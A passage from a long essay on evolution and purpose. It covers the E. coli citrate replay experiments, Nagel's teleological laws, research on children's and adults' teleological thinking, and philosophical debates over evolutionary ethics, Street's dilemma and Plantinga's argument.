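Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, also blame the choice of strain. A cell that imports citrate this way exports succinate, another food. The common laboratory strain K-12 can take the succinate back in, but Lenski's strain has a broken gene and needs an extra mutation to do so. They think all twelve flasks would probably have filled with citrate users quickly if Lenski had chosen K-12. But their 2016 experiments also produced citrate users from Lenski's ancestral strain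 in nine weeks, so the strain alone cannot explain the fifteen-year wait.

They also estimate that the two necessary mutations would occur together in about one cell in 10¹⁴. They say the experiment had produced roughly 10¹⁴ cells by then, so they see no need for a special history. The calculation does not explain why citrate use evolved again only from the later clones.

Both sets of results can be right, because how much history matters depends on the conditions. When citrate is almost the only food, selection can produce citrate users from many starting points. When the bacteria get fresh glucose every day, the population's past makes a large difference, and Minnich and Hovde acknowledge that no other population in Lenski's experiment has evolved the ability. The 2016 work refutes the idea that *E. coli* needs tens of thousands of generations to evolve citrate use, but not the claim that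 this population's history made it more likely.

The results of most other replay experiments fall between Gould's view and Conway Morris's. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies and found that replicate populations often reach similar fitness while differing more in their traits and genes. In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and gave them a different sugar, maltose. The populations at first differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations on it they had become much more alike in fitness.

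Recent studies suggest that repeatable evolution can also be contingent. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) reports extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency in the same experiment. Parallelism and contingency can coexist because, if a common mutation makes a second one useful, many populations may acquire the two in the same order. A study listed on the website of Lenski's experiment, the LTEE, found that even a community of only two strains may diversify in more than one way.

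### Thomas Nagel's teleological laws

The results of these experiments can all be explained without aims. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel) argued that aims may nevertheless be part of nature. He thinks a complete physical description of a brain leaves out what its experiences are like. Natural selection may explain why animals with certain brains survived, but not why those brains are conscious. He says something similar about our ability to recognise truths of logic and morality, which he believes hold whatever anyone thinks. In his view, a satisfactory explanation must show that beings with such minds were not a fluke.

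Nagel does not believe in God, so instead of a designer he proposes teleological laws, which need no mind to foresee the result. Suppose a molecule can change in two ways, each with a chance of one half under the laws of physics, and only one of them can eventually lead to conscious life. A teleological law might raise the chance of that change to 51% because of where it leads. The proposal requires physics to leave more than one future open, since otherwise there would be no chances to alter.

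Elliott Sober replied to Nagel in a 2012 review that remarkable things need not have been probable. Each of us exists because of a long series of unlikely meetings between our ancestors, and we can explain each meeting without supposing that nature favoured our birth. Nagel can answer that minds are more significant than any particular person's existence, but their importance to us is not evidence that the laws of nature made them likely.

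Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg objected that most philosophers and biologists do not believe that everything reduces to physics, so evolutionary theory would not fail if that reduction did. The geneticist H. Allen Orr pointed to the many successful organisms without minds, including bacteria, fungi and hundreds of thousands of species of flowering plants. If nature has a bias towards mind, it is hard to see in the overall record of life. A defender could reply that the laws only make minds likely to arise somewhere, but that would make the bias even harder to detect.

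The larger difficulty is that Nagel asks both what makes a brain conscious and how conscious creatures came to exist, and teleological laws answer only the second question. A law that made brains more likely would not explain why they are conscious. If some other principle connects certain kinds of brain with consciousness, selection can explain how those brains spread, provided they helped their owners to survive. Nagel would still regard the result as too accidental, but his argument then depends on the demand for probability that Sober rejects. Consciousness may be a serious problem for physical explanation, as Nagel argues, even if nature has no aims.

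### A law of increasing functional information

Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a different sort of law in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023). They argue that minerals, stars and living things all evolve in a broad sense. Under their law, a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of it undergo selection for a function. "Function" can mean simply lasting, so a stable mineral has a function in this sense.

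Functional information measures how rare it is for a configuration to perform a function at least as well as a chosen level:

I = −log₂ F

Here F is the fraction of all possible configurations that reach the level. If one in 1,024 strands of RNA of a certain length sticks to a target strongly enough, F is 1/1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If about one strand in a million reaches a higher strength, that strength corresponds to 20 bits. The target phrase in Dawkins's program corresponds to about 133 bits, because only one of the 27²⁸ possible strings matches it exactly.

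Meredith Root-Bernstein objected in a 2024 letter to the same journal that evolution is not driven towards increasing information and complexity. Part of the answer is that functional information is different from complexity. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman's group reported an experiment that selected a virus's RNA for rapid copying in a test tube. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. It had become simpler, but its functional information for rapid copying had presumably increased. Its functional information for infecting bacteria had fallen, because it could no longer infect them.

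The example also shows a weakness of the law, because the result depends on which function we choose. When defectors replace cooperators, average reproduction falls, but a supporter of the law can say that the relevant function is outcompeting one's neighbours. The law is very hard to refute if we may choose the function afterwards. If we must choose it beforehand, and selection does favour it, the law comes close to restating what selection does. To calculate the number, we also need to know how many of the possible configurations would work, which researchers can estimate for short molecules but nobody can for a whole animal.

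Wong and colleagues can reply that finding the same pattern outside biology is still informative. The dust that preceded the Solar System contained about a dozen kinds of mineral, and Earth today has some 6,000. But minerals do not pass on small improvements to offspring, so their history lacks the cumulative selection that produces eyes.

Even if the law holds, it gives evolution a direction but not a purpose. A mineral or an organism persists because of its present properties, not because its persistence will increase total functional information later. Nagel's laws would restore purpose in a much stronger sense, because a future outcome would help explain the steps that lead to it. But he did not propose a measurement that could be used to test whether such laws exist.

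## Why do people keep seeing purpose in nature?

Thomas Nagel reached his belief in natural purposes by argument, but many people see purpose in nature without any argument. Children, and adults who have to answer quickly, often agree that the sun shines so that plants and animals can live, although the sun has no history of selection that could give its light a purpose. Kant held that we must judge organisms as purposive, but psychologists have mostly tested how people judge nonliving things like rocks, clouds and rain, where even the selected-effect theory finds no function.

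### Why rocks are pointy

In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, the psychologist Deborah Kelemen (1999) tested 48 children from an American inner-city school and 16 university students. She showed them pictures of prehistoric animals and of four things found where the animals lived: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune and a green stone. Participants chose the explanation for each feature that made most sense to them. The physical explanation for the pointy rock was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. The other explanation gave a purpose that served either the rock itself (animals wouldn't sit on it and smash it) or others (itchy animals could scratch themselves on it).

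The results for the four nonliving things were:

| Group and average age | Chose a purpose serving the thing itself | Chose a purpose serving others | People who chose a purpose at least three times out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grade, 7 years | 78% | 63% | 11 of 16 |
| Second grade, 8 years | 72% | 78% | 12 of 16 |
| Fourth grade, 10 years | 44% | 69% | 7 of 16 |
| Adults | 13% | 9% | 0 of 16 |

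Guessing would give 50% in the two middle columns and about five people in the last. The younger children therefore preferred purposes, but the ten-year-olds as a group were not far from guessing. Even the adults chose a self-serving purpose 81% of the time for parts of animals, such as a long neck for grabbing fish.

Kelemen called the children's habit "promiscuous teleology". Frank Keil had earlier argued that children, like adults, limit purposes to living things and artefacts. He had asked children why a plant or an emerald was green, and second graders preferred a purpose for the plant and a physical cause for the emerald. Kelemen objected to the wording of the answers he offered. One was that being green "helps there be more of them", which sounds odd for emeralds whatever a child thinks about purpose. She used the more neutral "so that" instead.

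In a second study, with new participants, Kelemen first explained how clouds form from water vapour and asked the children to think like scientists. Only the fourth graders became less inclined to choose explanations based on purpose. She suggested that the habit grows out of children's early understanding of intention. Infants see people use objects to achieve goals, and children who don't know how rocks form may treat them as if someone had made them for a purpose.

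Parents do not seem to directly teach children to see purpose in nature. Kelemen and Casler interviewed Mexican-descent mothers over two weeks about their preschool children's questions. Most of the questions could have been requests for either a cause or a purpose, and the parents usually answered with a cause.

However, children's answers depend on how researchers ask the question. A child who picks a purpose from two prepared answers might never have thought of it alone. In 2018 Jonathan Halls and colleagues asked 66 children aged five to eight open and leading questions about ten natural phenomena. The children mentioned purposes far less often when the questions were open, and the researchers concluded that earlier work may have overestimated how readily children see purpose in nature.

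### Adults in a hurry

Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The Human Function Compunction*, asked whether adults outgrow the habit of seeing purpose in nature or only learn to suppress it. Participants judged whether explanations were correct, at high speed, at moderate speed or with no time limit. Those judging at high speed accepted more scientifically unwarranted explanations based on purpose, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". They made no more mistakes than the others on control sentences such as "hills form because floodwater freezes", so time pressure had not just made them careless in general.

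In 2013 Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston gave a similar test to 80 physical scientists from leading American universities. Those who had just over three seconds per sentence accepted 29% of the sentences that gave an unwarranted purpose, while those without a time limit accepted 15%. Live Science's *Even Scientists Unwittingly See Purpose in Nature* quotes one such sentence, which said that the Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from ultraviolet light. The scientists did better than college students with or without the time limit, but The Psychologist reports that humanities scholars in a follow-up study accepted no more than the scientists did. Scientific training in particular therefore seems to make little difference. Long education may help, or people who are good at such tasks may be more likely to become academics.

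Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, replicated the effect of time pressure. They analysed answers from 157 psychology students. About half had to respond within two seconds, and the rest had to wait ten seconds before responding. The hurried students accepted an average of 5.86 of nine sentences that stated unwarranted purposes, and the others accepted 4.52. Random answers would average 4.5, so random guessing under pressure cannot explain the rise. But the students who had to wait still accepted half of the sentences, so for them the belief in purpose was hardly a hidden default that careful thought corrects.

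### When knowledge is lost

Tania Lombrozo studied people with Alzheimer's disease to test whether people have a lifelong default preference for explaining things by their purpose. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist*, she expected dementia to weaken the causal beliefs that normally restrain this preference. *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease* (Lombrozo and Zaitchik, 2006) is an early report on 17 patients, 12 healthy people of similar age and 12 young adults. Each answered ten questions by choosing between an explanation by purpose and one by mechanism. Four questions were about things such as cars and eyes, for which adults usually accept purposes, and six were about things such as mountains and the sun.

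The patients chose purposes more often than the other groups, especially for the six things that do not normally have them. In the full study, published in 2007, Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik concluded that an underlying tendency to see the world in terms of functions lasts throughout life.

The results also fit a weaker conclusion. Lombrozo and Zaitchik themselves suggest that people accept a purpose when they lack the causal knowledge to rule it out. Young children do not yet have this knowledge, patients may have lost it or be unable to retrieve it, and a scientist may not recall it within three seconds. People could then be falling back on purpose when no mechanism comes to mind, rather than always suppressing a belief in it.

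### Is the tendency universal?

Kelemen first tested children in the United States, an unusually religious country. Kelemen (2003), in *British and American children's preferences for teleo-functional explanations of the natural world*, compared them with British children, who also preferred to explain nonliving things by their purpose. The review *Religion and Morality* adds that young American children tend to prefer creation as an explanation for natural things whether or not they come from fundamentalist communities, and that children from the two backgrounds diverge only later.

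To separate the effects of age and schooling, Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, tested Romani adults in Romania. Those with little schooling were more willing than highly schooled adults to attribute purposes to nonliving nature, so growing up does not end the habit by itself. That study took place in a largely Christian country, so Rottman et al. (2017) turned to China, where the philosophical and religious traditions are very different, and found that time pressure increased acceptance of unwarranted purposes there too.

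These studies make it unlikely that Christian teaching alone produces the tendency to see purpose in nature, but they do not show that the tendency is innate. Children everywhere grow up among tools and people who use them, and could learn it that way. Cultures may also differ in how they understand sentences about purpose in nature.

### What do people mean when they agree?

The sentence "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" is ambiguous because "so that" can introduce either a purpose or a result, and animals can in fact breathe as a result of what plants do. Some psychologists argue that people who say rain clouds are for giving animals water may be describing how the parts of an environment depend on each other, without believing that anyone designed the clouds or that the animals' thirst explains why clouds exist.

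This reading is plausible for oxygen and rain. It works less well for Kelemen's rocks, because she asked why they were pointy and offered a physical cause as the alternative. It also fits poorly with a 2015 study by Elisa Järnefelt, Caitlin Canfield and Kelemen, who showed people photographs and asked whether some being had purposefully made the thing in each one, which is a question about origin rather than usefulness. Even nonreligious adults said yes more often for natural things when they had to answer quickly, although hurry could also have made them press "yes" too readily.

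Some participants may also answer carelessly. Davenport and Coley excluded 58 of their 215 original participants for failing attention checks or not finishing, which suggests that inattention is common in such surveys. Control sentences help detect it because someone who agrees with everything will also accept obviously false ones. Kelemen and Rosset's controls are evidence against general carelessness, but they don't show how participants interpreted the purposes they accepted.

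Researchers also disagree about whether people who see purposes in nature imagine a mind behind them. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports that people who tend to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things accept more purposes in nature, even after controlling for belief in God and the ability to inhibit intuitive answers. But Davenport and Coley found no link between accepting such purposes and skill at working out what other people believe. *Reasons Things Happen for a Reason* addresses the question by distinguishing Dennett's intentional stance, which explains things by beliefs and desires, from his design stance, which explains them by function. Someone taking the design stance can ask what a cloud is for, as they might ask about an unfamiliar tool, without wondering what anybody wanted.

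### Learning natural selection

Students who think in terms of purpose often misunderstand evolution. In 1990, Beth Bishop and Charles Anderson reported on college students who were asked to explain how cheetahs that run at 60 miles an hour evolved from ancestors that could run at only 20. Many said that cheetahs became faster because they needed speed to catch prey. This explanation treats need as the cause of variation, an idea that Luria and Delbrück's experiment gave biologists reason to reject. It also leaves out the fact that slower cheetahs had fewer young.

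M. Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues followed undergraduates through a course on evolutionary medicine in 2017. Students who accepted fewer unwarranted purpose-based explanations at the start learned more about natural selection. Religiosity helped to predict whether students accepted evolution, but not how much they learned about selection. A student can therefore accept evolution but misunderstand how it works, or understand the theory and reject it. The study does not prove that purpose-based thinking made selection harder to learn, because some other ability might affect both.

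Teaching can change how students answer. In 2022 Jason Wingert and colleagues reported on a course in human evolution that directly challenged purpose-based explanations of adaptation. By the end, students endorsed fewer such explanations and understood natural selection better, while students in a comparison course showed no similar change. The researchers called the study exploratory and did not assign students to the courses at random. In Davenport and Coley's experiment, some students read a short text about where teleology is and isn't appropriate, then made up purpose-based explanations of their own. The researchers expected this to encourage such thinking, but these students accepted an average of 4.66 of the nine sentences, compared with 5.55 among students who had read something else. The experiment lasted only one session, so it is unclear how long the improvement would last.

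Children can learn how natural selection works without foresight, despite their fondness for explanations that involve purpose. Kelemen and colleagues wrote a picture book in 2014 about pilosas, imaginary animals that eat insects with their trunks. When the insects move into narrow underground tunnels, pilosas with thinner trunks get more food and have more young, and after many generations most pilosas have thin trunks. Children aged five to eight understood selection much better after hearing the story, and many could apply it to a different animal three months later.

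Teachers who banned every "in order to" would also lose good explanations, such as Darwin's account of why cowslips have two forms of flower. The biologist Kostas Kampourakis argued in 2020 that the obstacle is the assumption of design or need, not teleology itself. The review *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* warns against assuming that experts who reason about organisms as agents will inevitably settle for untested stories. Such shorthand is acceptable if they can replace it with a history of variation and reproduction, and test that history.

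### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Kelemen told reporters that our minds may be "naturally more geared to religion than science". Even if she is right, that would not show whether there is purpose in nature. Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. An anxious man may believe he is ill because he is anxious, but his doctor still has to examine him to find out whether he is.

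Psychology can, however, weaken one kind of evidence. Suppose someone believes in design simply because nature looks designed. How much that impression counts for depends on how likely people would be to have it in each case:

odds of purpose after the impression = odds before × (chance of the impression if there is purpose) / (chance of the impression if there is none)

If people would have the impression of purpose three times in four whether or not nature has purposes, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the impression doesn't change the odds that it does. Similarly, a smoke alarm that rings all day is not evidence for or against a fire. Philosophers have made similar arguments against moral beliefs, which also require a reason to think we would hold those beliefs whether or not they were true.

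Paley based his argument on facts about the fish's lens that would be true even if he were biased toward seeing purpose. Evidence of that bias gives us a reason to check his inference carefully, but it doesn't provide another explanation of the lens. Darwin's theory does, so it damages the design argument in a way that Kelemen's experiments cannot.

A believer may say that God gave people the tendency to see purpose in nature so that they would recognise his work. John Calvin taught that everyone has a natural sense of the divine, and Plantinga has defended a version of this idea. If God exists, the tendency might then be a good guide to some truths. But someone who trusts it for this reason has already assumed that God exists, so it cannot also be independent evidence for him. It would have to be a rough guide in any case, since few believers think that God made rocks pointy so that animals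 could scratch themselves.

The experiments cannot rule out the believer's view either. Researchers treat the statement that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe as a mistake, because photosynthesis and its evolution explain the oxygen without that purpose. Someone who believes that God planned the whole system may accept the biology and still agree with the statement. Gray probably would have, and a psychologist could not have judged from his answer whether he understood photosynthesis.

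## What does an unintended origin mean for human purposes and beliefs?

If nobody intended human beings to exist, people may wonder whether their lives have a purpose and whether they can trust their evolved minds. Gray avoided these worries by believing that God had planned the whole system. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that after Darwin we should stop asking about ultimate purposes and ask more useful questions.

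### What Dewey thought Darwin had ended

John Dewey (1909), in *The Influence of Darwin on Philosophy*, pointed out that using the words "origin" and "species" together was a revolt against the older philosophy, in which a species was a fixed form. The idea of a fixed form came from watching countless seeds of one kind grow into the same form without any contact between them. Aristotle called this form *eidos*, which medieval philosophers translated as "species". On Dewey's account, philosophers came to see all of nature as growing towards ends, and thought that real knowledge meant grasping what is permanent behind the changes.

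Physicists had already stopped looking for ends, but plants and animals still seemed impossible to explain without them. Dewey thought this was why the methods of physics had not spread through biology to the study of mind and politics. After the *Origin*, he argued, philosophers could stop looking for absolute origins and final goals and ask instead which particular conditions produce the things we value, and what follows from them.

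Dewey recalled the old joke about the man who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive" power. Even if true, this explanation would not help anyone get a tired patient to sleep or revive a poisoned one. Dewey thought a proof that life serves some final goal would be equally useless, because disease and error would remain. He also thought belief in a higher cause had let people hand over problems they could now learn to deal with themselves.

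Dewey set aside the belief in an ultimate purpose without claiming to have refuted it. "We do not solve them: we get over them," he wrote of old questions. But people can lose interest in a question that still makes sense. Dewey thought this one was meaningless because we can know only particular changes and their consequences, but a believer need not accept that limit on knowledge. He was more convincing when he denied that things lose their value once we know their causes. Friendship is no less worth having because a psychologist can explain how people become friends.

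Sigmund Freud gave a gloomier interpretation in 1917, when he counted Darwin's theory as the second of three blows to human self-regard. In his account, Copernicus had moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin had put humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis, Freud's own contribution, had shown that people do not fully control their own minds. This describes how some people felt, but it does not show that they were right to feel humbled, since the Earth's position was never a measure of the importance of those living on it.

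### The purpose of a life and purposes in a life

Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, quotes a summary of the naturalist's creed by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who does not accept it himself. According to this creed, humans are the product of physical processes that "did not have them, or anything else, in mind", and the belief that we have an eternal purpose is a comforting myth. Some people go further and conclude that human lives have no purpose of any kind. Their reasoning seems to be:

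1. Nobody made human beings for a purpose.
2. A human life has a purpose only if somebody made human beings for one.
3. Therefore, human lives have no purpose.

Evolutionary theory does not establish the first premise, since it is compatible with a God who planned the result. But the second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. The purpose *of* a life is a derived purpose, what somebody made or uses a person for, while purposes *in* a life are the aims a person adopts. A woman who spends thirty years restoring a polluted river has a purpose of the second kind, whether or not anyone planned her birth.

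Having a purpose in the first sense does not guarantee having one in the second. Parents sometimes conceive a child partly so that her umbilical cord blood can treat a sick sibling. That child has an assigned purpose from the start, but she must still work out what to do with her life.

The philosopher Kurt Baier argued in a 1957 lecture that assigning a purpose to a person can be degrading. Asking a man in livery at a garden party what he is for would insult him, because it treats him as a tool. Thomas Nagel argued in his 1971 essay *The Absurd* that if we learned other creatures were raising us for food, we would know what we were for, but that would not give our lives meaning.

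A believer can answer that farmers raise livestock for the farmers' own benefit, whereas in Christian teaching the end for which God made people is also their own greatest good. The Westminster Shorter Catechism of the 1640s says that our chief end is "to glorify God, and to enjoy him forever". A person could still have this purpose after every project they had chosen failed, and death would not end it. Advice to choose a purpose would not have helped the novelist Leo Tolstoy, who already had several. In *A Confession* he described how, despite his fame, wealth and family, he could no longer see why he should do anything if death would wipe it all out.

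This reply gives a good reason to want a purpose from God, but it does not show that the second premise is true. It also implies that such a purpose is valuable only if it is good for us. If a powerful creator had made us to torment each other, we would have no reason to comply. People who think nobody made them can therefore still ask which aims are worth adopting. They do lose the assurance that anything they achieve will last. Choosing an aim is also not enough to make it worthwhile, since a person could choose to spend a lifetime counting blades of grass.

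### Reasons without a reasoner

In Plato's account, a mind came first and designed everything else. Daniel Dennett reversed this order in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), where minds are late products of a process without foresight. He liked to quote an anonymous critic of the 1860s, who complained that on Darwin's theory it is possible to make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. The critic called this a "strange inversion of reasoning". Dennett accepted the description but thought the inversion was correct.

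A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of its foster parents' nest. The reason, according to Dennett, is that the chick then gets all the food. The chick does not know this, and for millions of years nobody did. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales" and held that they existed long before any creature could represent one. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compared Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona with a termite mound, which can look very similar. Gaudí had drawings and arguments for his design, but no termite has any idea of the mound as a whole.

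On this view, human intentions are real even though they came from something without intentions, just as living things are alive even though they came from lifeless chemicals. Dennett also expected many intermediate cases between termites and architects, which is consistent with his intentional stance, which he applied even to thermostats.

Jerry Fodor replied in 1996 that only something with a mind can act for a reason. Mother Nature does not exist, he argued, so she cannot have had reasons, and our intentions cannot derive from hers. Dennett can restate his claim without Mother Nature and still explain why cuckoos eject eggs. Cuckoos that ejected eggs got more food and left more descendants, so getting more food is the selected effect of the behaviour.

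A reason why something happened need not be a reason in favour of it. A storm may be the reason why a bridge fell, but it does not count in favour of the bridge's falling. Likewise, extra food explains why selection favoured the cuckoo's habit, but does not settle whether anything makes the habit good. People who look to evolution for moral guidance often treat the first kind of reason as if it were the second.

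### Should we follow evolution's example?

Herbert Spencer tried to base ethics on evolution in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He thought that conduct evolves along with bodies, from the aimless movements of simple animals to actions well fitted to their ends. The most evolved conduct, and in his view the best, makes life longer and fuller for the individual, offspring and other people together. He expected human nature to adapt to social life until people helped each other gladly, without a sense of duty. He approved of private charity but opposed state aid to the poor, partly because he thought it interfered with this adaptation.

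Spencer's view also depended on a premise from outside biology. He admitted that a longer life is better only if it contains more pleasure than pain, and no fact about evolution establishes that pleasure is good. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore accused him of inferring "better" from "more evolved" without argument.

Thomas Huxley, a friend of Spencer's, attacked the whole approach in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in 1893. He warned that "fittest" sounds like "best", but which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley pointed out that immoral feelings evolved just as moral ones did, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He concluded that society makes moral progress by combating the natural process rather than imitating it. A year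 later he compared civilisation to a garden, which lasts only as long as the gardener keeps out the weeds.

Huxley's gardener is also a product of nature. Cooperation can evolve, and inclusive fitness explains how it does so among relatives. Huxley granted that ethics is, strictly speaking, part of the natural process. He exaggerated the conflict between ethics and nature, but his argument about the thief doesn't depend on that conflict. If kindness and cruelty both evolved, kindness cannot be better simply because it evolved.

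The biologist E. O. Wilson revived the hope of a biological ethics in *Sociobiology* (1975). As Rebus Community's *Evolutionary Ethics* recounts, he suggested that the time might have come to take ethics temporarily "from the hands of the philosophers", and the suggestion caused an outcry well beyond universities. *Evolution to Autonomy* sets out the historian Paul Farber's reply that biology may explain where our acquisitive and religious impulses came from, but their origins do not determine what we should do when the two conflict.

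James Rachels claimed in *Created from Animals* (1990) that Darwin's theory matters to ethics indirectly. Many people believe that human life has a special worth, or dignity, that other animals' lives lack. Rachels thought this belief had rested on the claims that God made humans in his image and that only humans are rational. Darwin gave a different account of our origin and showed that other animals have some of our mental abilities to a lesser degree. Rachels accepted that this does not prove human dignity to be an illusion, but he argued that people should reconsider a belief if their reasons for it fail.

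Rachels proposed replacing human dignity with "moral individualism", the view that we should treat an individual according to its own characteristics rather than its species. If it is wrong to confine a person alone in a cage because isolation makes people miserable, it is wrong to do the same to a chimpanzee that would suffer in the same way. A defender of dignity can reply that human dignity depends on what humans can do now, such as act on moral principles, whatever their ancestors were like. The discovery that we evolved would not then undermine dignity, but infants and people with severe dementia cannot act on principles, so their dignity would need another basis. Believers can also hold that God used evolution to make humans in his image. Rachels's argument is therefore strongest against someone who has already given up the religious basis for dignity.

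### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Huxley assumed that kindness is better than cruelty. Sharon Street asked how evolved creatures could know this. Darwin had come close to her question in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he thought that if people were raised under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would regard it as a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, aimed her argument at realism, the view that some truths about what is good, or what we have reason to do, hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. A realist might say that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it after careful thought. The argument runs as follows:

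1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Either this influence has some relation to the independent truths about value, or it has none.
3. If it has none, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.
4. If there is a relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Realism therefore cannot give a satisfactory account of how our values evolved.

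For the first premise, Street points to judgements that are common across cultures. People think they have reason to stay alive, to return favours, and to do more for their own children than for strangers. We can imagine people with the opposite beliefs, but such beliefs would have made their ancestors less likely to leave descendants. She thinks selection acted on inherited tendencies simpler than full moral judgements, such as a chimpanzee's feeling that a threat to its young calls for a response, and that these tendencies influenced the judgements people later learned to put into words. If we had evolved like lions, she suggests, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's children. She calls the details speculative and makes her conclusion conditional on their being roughly right.

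If there is no relation, Street says, our position is like setting off for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, so that we would arrive only by luck. A realist could answer that reflection serves as a compass. Street replies that we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, which evolution has influenced too. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, likewise denies that moral reflection is independent of our evolved tendencies.

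But moral opinion can change much faster than genes. In 2016 Michael Huemer argued that the spread of liberal values over the past few centuries, including the rejection of slavery, is best explained by people discovering moral truths. If so, selection has shaped our mature judgements less than Street supposes. Culture can also spread mistakes, though, so Huemer needs a reason to think this change was a discovery.

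Street's fourth premise compares two explanations of why parents value their children. On the "tracking" account, selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth that they should care for their offspring. On her "adaptive link" account, ancestors who felt they should care for their offspring did so, and more of those offspring survived. The second explanation works whether or not that judgement is true. It also explains tendencies that many of us now reject, such as favouring our own group over outsiders.

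She accepts that selection often favours true beliefs, since an animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death. But some kinds of truth make no difference to survival. Most organisms, for example, would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves. An independent moral truth cannot physically harm an organism, so the realist has to explain why perceiving it would help.

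Street's own solution is that truths about value depend on our attitudes. Since evolution helped to shape those attitudes, the match between our values and the truths about value would be no coincidence. But people with the values of Darwin's imaginary bees might then be right, by their own standards, to kill their brothers, and we could not say that they had overlooked anything.

### A third factor

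In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, David Enoch (2010) describes a relation between evolution and value that Street's fourth premise does not allow for. Two things can be correlated without either causing the other if they have a common explanation, as when ice-cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather. Enoch offers an evolutionary explanation of this kind, which he likens to a pre-established harmony. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains, the argument assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures that survived, so it also favoured a tendency to value things that promote survival. If survival is good, many of those things are worth valuing. Our beliefs about value therefore tend to be true, although the truths did not cause them.

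Someone who doubts our value judgements will ask how we know that survival is good. Darwin's bee-people could use an argument of the same form as Enoch's to say that killing one's brothers is good, that selection led them to think so, and that their beliefs are therefore reliable.

A realist can point out that we cannot defend our eyesight without relying on our senses at some stage. But we understand how light from a crocodile reaches the eye, and why ancestors who missed the crocodile left fewer descendants. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, Dogramaci contrasts this case with morality and asks whether we can say that evolution selected for reliable moral thinking without begging the question. Katia Vavova, whose view Corin Katzke discusses in a defence of Street, holds that the two sides disagree about whether we may appeal to "obvious" truths about value when correcting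 for evolution's influence.

Enoch shows that realism is compatible with evolution, and that if survival is good, the fit between our values and the truth need not be a coincidence. But he gives no independent evidence that survival is good to someone who has begun to doubt it. Even if survival is good, that leaves much of morality unexplained, including why we should be fair to strangers who can do nothing for us.

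Philosophers have more recently asked whether independent truths about value would settle how to live even if we knew them. Street imagined two communities whose word "good" refers to different natural properties, and argued that no independent standard would show which used it correctly. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) reports Timothy Williamson's 2025 reply that both communities could still be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind. Clarke-Doane agrees, but thinks this does nothing to solve the practical problem of how to live.

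Suppose that we *ought* to kill one person to save five, but that by another community's standard, *ought\**, we should let the five die. A visitor who knows every fact about both standards still has to decide which to follow. Adding that she ought to follow the first does not help, because she ought\* to follow the second. Clarke-Doane concludes that a commitment or an intention settles the matter, not a further fact. A realist may reply that knowing what you ought to do *is* having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settling" is a matter of fact, it will have a rival too, and we will have to choose again.

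If he is right, the problem also affects purposes that come from outside us. A person who discovered what God had made humans for would know one more fact, but would still have to decide whether to live by it. Many believers would accept this, since their traditions describe people who know God's will and refuse it.

### Can evolved minds trust themselves?

Plantinga extends the doubt from values to beliefs of every kind. His target is not evolution but its combination with naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. Let N stand for naturalism, E for the claim that we evolved as biologists say, and R for the claim that our ways of forming beliefs are reliable, so that most of the beliefs they produce are true. His argument has four steps:

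1. The probability of R, given N and E, is low.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has a reason to stop believing R.
3. That person then has a reason to doubt every belief they hold, including N and E.
4. It is therefore irrational to accept N and E together.

Plantinga's argument starts from an 1881 letter in which Darwin wrote of a "horrid doubt" about whether we can trust the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals. Darwin was discussing one conviction, that the universe is not the result of chance. Plantinga extends the doubt to all our beliefs, arguing that selection acts on behaviour and affects beliefs only through it.

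Plantinga considers creatures like us on another planet and asks how their beliefs might relate to their behaviour. The beliefs might not cause behaviour at all. They might cause it only through their physical properties in the brain, not through their content. They might cause it through their content but be harmful. In these three cases, he argues, selection would have no tendency to make the beliefs true. The beliefs might also cause useful behaviour through their content, as we normally suppose ours do. Plantinga thinks that reliability is less likely than it seems even then, because a false belief can produce the right action when paired with a suitable desire. In his example, a prehistoric man called Paul runs from a tiger because he wants to pet it and believes that running away is the best way to do so.

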